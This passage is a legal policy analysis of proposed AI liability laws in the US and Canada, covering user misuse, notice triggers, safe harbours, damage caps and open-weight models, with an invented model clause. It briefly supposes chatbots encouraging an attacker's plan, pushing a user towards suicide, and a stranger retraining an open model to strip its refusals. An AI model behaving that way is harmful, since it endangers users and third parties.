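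The federal AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would class AI systems as products so that injured people can bring product liability claims (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). A developer could be liable for a defective design, inadequate warnings, a broken express warranty or an unreasonably dangerous product (PolicySoup, *AI LEAD Act*). All four grounds concern the model, so a victim whose attacker the company had already flagged would have to argue that serving the attacker was a design defect, or rely on state negligence law.

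Canada's Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, relies on a regulator instead of lawsuits. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on 5 December that a House of Commons committee had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year.

| Text | What it would change for victims of misuse | Latest stage found |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (US) | Federal product liability claims | Senate Judiciary Committee |
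| Illinois SB 3502 | Similar claims under state law | Introduced February 2026 |
| California SB 813 | Nothing directly, since it only prepares for outside AI assessors | Law since September 2026, without its original liability shield |
| House draft (US) | Would block some state AI laws for three years | Draft published June 2026 |
| Senate draft (US) | Would create a federal duty of care and override state AI laws | Talks stalled by late September 2026 |
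| Bill C-34 (Canada) | Safety duties for chatbots, enforced with penalties | Commons committee |

### Who the law covers

The AI LEAD Act defines its defendants broadly. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products*, a developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, and a deployer is anyone who uses or operates one, even for personal purposes. A man who uses a chatbot to plan a poisoning would therefore be a deployer. The bill makes deployers liable for intentional misuse, but in this case that mostly gives the victim another way to sue the poisoner, who was already liable.

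It is harder to decide how a statute should treat a company that builds an app on someone else's model. Under the AI LEAD Act, such a deployer can seek dismissal if the model's developer is available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. That is sensible when the defect was in the model from the start. In a misuse case it could release the wrong defendant, because the deployer may have the user's name, payment card and whole conversation, while the developer sees only a stream of requests. If courts kept dismissing the company that had received the warning, that would show the legislature had chosen the wrong rule.

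California's 2025 law barring defendants from blaming harm on an autonomous AI avoids this problem in one respect. It applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the system, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

A rule based on what a company knew about a user would almost never apply to the publisher of an open-weight model. A legislature could leave publishers under ordinary negligence law, write a separate rule for careless releases, or make publishers strictly liable. If companies began publishing the models they found hardest to police, that would suggest the rule was too lenient. Strict liability would probably drive out careful publishers, such as universities, before it affected anonymous ones.

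Bill C-34 covers a chatbot only if it communicates over the internet, is publicly accessible in Canada and can simulate a sustained human-like relationship (Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act*). A website running an open-weight model as a chatbot could meet that definition. A copy of the model on the user's own computer would not, and a tool that only drafts letters probably wouldn't either. MediaPolicy.ca describes the bill as aimed at major chatbots. One reason to exempt small services is that small companies may lack the staff to comply with complicated rules, as AI Frontiers points out. But users banned from a large service could then move to an exempt one.

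### Which harms count

Death, bodily injury and property damage are the easiest harms for a statute to cover, because negligence law already compensates them. Fraud may well be the most common serious misuse, but it is harder to cover because ordinary negligence law usually gives its victims nothing for a purely financial loss. A statute that excluded fraud would compensate the victims of rare attacks but not the much larger group of fraud victims. If the statute covered every financial loss, providers might refuse routine requests for business letters, because a scammer's letter looks much like anyone else's. A compromise would be to cover financial losses only when the provider had actual notice of the fraud.

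The statute should also say explicitly that it protects people who never used the product. The section headings in the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), the AI LEAD Act as introduced, refer to "harm to business or consumer", which describes such people awkwardly. By contrast, according to AI Frontiers, Rhode Island's S0358, which was before a state senate committee in June 2025, would have made developers liable for injuries to non-users whenever the AI's conduct would have been negligent or intentional in a human, even if the developer had been careful. That rule would suit an AI agent that cheats someone by itself, but it is less clear that a model commits a wrong of its own when it answers a poisoner's question.

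C-34's definition of content that incites violence covers active encouragement and threats, but not calm, accurate help with a private attack. A chatbot that told a user his plan was wise would come closer to meeting that definition than one that corrected a mistake in the plan without comment. A liability statute that copied the definition would miss much of the most useful help a model can give a criminal. C-34's separate definition of terrorist content does include giving instructions or training.

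### What triggers liability

Actual notice is the clearest trigger for liability, but in the invented example of the $40 million monitoring programme, it made not monitoring the cheapest policy. A trigger that also covers what reasonable monitoring would have found avoids this problem but is vaguer.

C-34 contains two possible descriptions of a dangerous user. Its crisis rule applies when a user "expresses" an intention to commit an act that could cause death or serious bodily harm. Its disclosure rule covers content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will commit such an act. A user who researches a victim's movements without announcing a plan could meet the second description but not the first. Neither description requires the danger to be imminent, unlike the standard OpenAI used when it reviewed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account.

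If the threshold for reporting users to police is too high, investigators will keep finding that reviewers were alarmed before an attack but had no duty to act. If it is too low, police will receive many reports about novelists and people in despair.

Dram shop laws rarely need to address how long a warning about a drunk customer lasts, because he is sober by the next day. A threat typed into a chatbot could matter for months. If warnings expired after 90 days, the one the company had about the Tumbler Ridge shooter would have lapsed well before the attack, but a warning that never expired could exclude someone for life over a single incident. A statute could set a period, perhaps a year, and let the user ask for an earlier review.

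### What the provider must then do

The threat should determine whether a statute makes the provider refuse, close the account or tell the police. Refusing is enough for someone who asks an isolated question out of curiosity. Closing the account is more appropriate for persistent fraud. A credible threat to kill someone justifies a report, because the user can carry it out without the chatbot.

Under section 51 of Canada's Bill C-34, if a user expresses an intention to cause death or serious harm, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where they can talk to a human being. The bill's chatbot duties do not include telling the police. Section 58 requires a company to disclose the criteria and processes, "if any", that it uses to decide whether to notify the police, along with the number of notifications and the agencies it contacted.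 A company without any criteria could apparently comply by reporting that it has none.

This is close to the transparency that Michael Geist recommended after the shooting. British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but thought it fell short (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). In September she asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to hold someone accountable for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat*, 2026). A few days later, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, though it wasn't clear whether he meant C-34 or a new bill (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

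Privacy advocates object that even the current bill goes too far. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* describes section 51 as referring conversations to crisis services, which might include the police. But the section only requires the chatbot to direct the user to the service, not to send the conversation anywhere. The article's concern about section 58 is more reasonable. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* explains that companies must publish their safety plans and disclose how often they notify the police. A company with a low number might start reporting more people just to look responsible.

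Parliament could add a reporting duty by amendment. The government could perhaps add one by regulation, because section 52 lets regulations prescribe further measures for these emergencies. Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) criticises the bill for leaving dozens of important issues to regulations. The criticism is persuasive for a reporting duty, because such a duty would affect the privacy of millions of people and legislators ought to debate it openly.

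### The safe harbour

The safe harbour in California's SB 813 narrowed as legislators examined it. The March 2025 version would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by models certified by private bodies that the attorney general had chosen (California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025)). By May, the bill instead offered developers a rebuttable presumption that they had used reasonable care (California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025)).

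Immunity defeats the suit even if the victim can prove carelessness, while a rebuttable presumption lets the suit continue. The presumption may change less than it seems to, because a negligence plaintiff already has to prove carelessness. It would mainly help companies win before trial and give jurors a reason to trust the certificate.

By July 2026, SB 813 covered safety standards and auditing, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The version that became law in September requires a state agency to take steps by 2028 towards choosing independent organisations to assess AI risks. The official summary reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) mentions no protection from lawsuits.

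Certification is also an imperfect fit for misuse, because it can show that a model usually refuses dangerous requests but not whether staff ignored one user's threats. The Texas safe harbour for bars does not protect an employer who encouraged over-serving, and an AI version could similarly exclude companies whose managers overrule a reviewer without recording a reason. Certifying bodies might also compete for customers by being lenient. A legislature could check for this by comparing how often users of certified and uncertified companies cause harm.

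Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a federal bill from June 2025, would have shielded AI developers from liability only when professionals such as doctors or lawyers used their systems, and only if the developers published documentation about the model. A shield is easier to justify for professional use than for anonymous use by the public, because professionals are trained to check the answers and owe their clients a duty.

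### Caps and shares

An Illinois-style cap on damages per victim would not help an AI provider's insurer much. At about $90,000 a victim, a provider could owe up to about $90 million if a user injured 1,000 people and $9 billion if a user defrauded 100,000. Capping liability per incident would make it easier to insure but could leave each victim with very little. Under a $50 million cap, 1,000 victims would receive at most an average of $50,000 each.

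If a cap on damages is too low, providers can treat liability as a modest fee. In the invented example, the provider stopped monitoring when victims recovered less than about 57% of their losses, and a cap could easily push recovery below that level. If the cap is too high, or there is none, insurers might stop offering coverage, as they did for some bars in the 1980s.

How the statute divides damages could depend on notice. A company that should have found a warning but didn't might pay only for its own share of the fault, while one whose staff had read the warning might be jointly liable for the attacker's share too. But this rule would give companies another reason not to read flagged conversations, so the statute would also need a firm duty to review them.

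### Who may sue

The AI LEAD Act would let individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue, with a four-year time limit. It would also apply to harm that happened before it passed, if the suit was filed afterwards. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg expects objections to this about due process and fairness. Applying the law to past conduct would compensate more victims, but it can't deter conduct that has already happened.

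When only the government can enforce the rules, victims depend on its priorities. According to DLA Piper (2026), a company that violates C-34 could face a penalty of $10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and a criminal fine of $20 million or 5% for the most serious offences. That money would go to the government. A victim could still sue for negligence in a Canadian court and use a breach of the statute as evidence, but the breach alone wouldn't establish liability.

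A person who misuses the model should have no claim for his own injuries, as Illinois already provides for drinkers. This rule wouldn't bar a claim by a user whom the model harmed, such as a person it pushed towards suicide. A user like Stein-Erik Soelberg, who was arguably both a victim and an attacker, is a difficult case, and a legislature could leave such cases to ordinary tort law.

### Whether other claims survive

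New Jersey made its dram shop statute the only route to compensation from a bar. This gives businesses certainty, but it is harsh if the statute covers only a narrow kind of carelessness, because someone injured by another kind has no claim. The AI LEAD Act would displace state law only where the two conflict, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, which counts about 100 AI measures passed in 38 states in 2025.

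Companies object to following many different state laws, which is the main argument for federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state ones. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on many state AI regulations in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a milder draft that would override some state laws for three years. A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

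The draft House bill concerns state laws "targeting the development of AI models" (quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). That wording probably wouldn't cover a general negligence suit, since negligence law applies to everyone. There is a fair chance it wouldn't cover a state statute on how companies treat dangerous customers either. It is much more likely to cover a state rule on releasing open-weight models, because publication is arguably part of development.

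In September, Senate negotiators were working on a broader bargain that would combine a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By 29 September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bill before the November election (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The value of such a bargain to victims depends on whether they could sue under the federal duty. If only an agency could enforce it, the bill might resemble the 2005 liability shield for the gun industry, with a regulator added. In October a House Democrat instead proposed a draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

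### One clause and four cases

The following clause is invented. It combines the choices that seem most defensible above, and applying it to specific cases shows where it fails.

1. A company that runs an AI model for a user is liable for death, bodily injury or property damage that the user deliberately causes to someone else if the company knew, or would have known through reasonable monitoring, that the user was likely to cause such harm, and did not respond reasonably.
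2. A reasonable response includes refusing to serve that person, using available means to recognise them if they return, and reporting a serious threat to life.
3. A company that follows a state-approved review procedure has a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, unless managers overruled a reviewer without recording a reason.
4. The company pays only its own share of the damages, unless an employee had read the messages that revealed the danger.
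5. The publisher of an open-weight model is liable only if publishing it was careless. Ordinary rules on causation apply, and other claims survive.

Suppose a company's reviewers read a user's threats and close his account, but nobody calls the police, and he opens a new account and attacks someone. The company still had notice, because it knew about the person. If he reused his phone number, the company also failed to use an available way to recognise him. If he used a new email address and a free account, its only failure may be that it didn't report him.

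The victim must still prove that a report would probably have stopped the attack. A victim who can show only a 30% chance recovers nothing, even with nearly perfect proof of notice, so the clause would be weakest in the case that prompted people to want one. The legislature could instead let courts award 30% of the damages, as some states do for medical mistakes. Over ten such cases, the company would pay the equivalent of three full awards, matching the three attacks that reports would have prevented on average. Under the ordinary rule, it would pay nothing.

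*Ordinary questions.* A user asks a few questions that thousands of others ask and then hurts someone. Under the clause, the company isn't liable, because reasonable monitoring would not have identified him. This is hard on the victim, but making the company pay would encourage it to stop answering those questions for everyone else. The outcome is less certain if the questions were alarming when read together. An approved procedure could specify how much of a conversation the software must consider, which would be fairer to both sides than leaving a jury to decide afterward.

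A developer publishes an open-weight model that refuses dangerous requests. A stranger retrains it to stop refusing and posts the new version, which someone else downloads and uses to injure a neighbour. Nobody ran the model for the attacker, so the first paragraph doesn't apply. The original developer is liable only if it should have tested how easily people could remove the refusals and what the model could then do.

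The stranger who modified the model also published weights and looks careless, but may be anonymous or have no money. The AI LEAD Act covers much the same person by treating someone who makes substantial modifications as a developer, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026) would make a deployer who substantially changes the product liable as a developer. Neither rule ensures that this person can pay. If the modified model can do serious damage, the legislature will need rules that apply before publication, because the victim may never find a defendant worth suing.

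*A business customer's app.* A company builds a letter-writing app on a provider's hosted model, and a user of the app sends threats to his former wife and then attacks her. The app company had received complaints about him, while the provider knew only that the app sent a lot of traffic. The clause doesn't say which company "runs" the model for the user, but on a literal reading it is the provider, even though the provider knew less about him.

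A better wording would impose the duty on any company that can cut off the user, and separately on a provider that keeps supplying an app after learning that the app's operator ignores dangerous customers. The second situation resembles the City of Gary's complaint that gun makers kept supplying the few shops known for illegal sales. The statute would also have to override any rule that releases the app company from the suit because the provider is richer.

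If the same user had emptied strangers' bank accounts instead, the victims could not recover under the clause, because it excludes financial loss. To cover fraud, the drafters would have to decide whether one complaint about a scammer gives an app company actual notice of everything he does afterwards.
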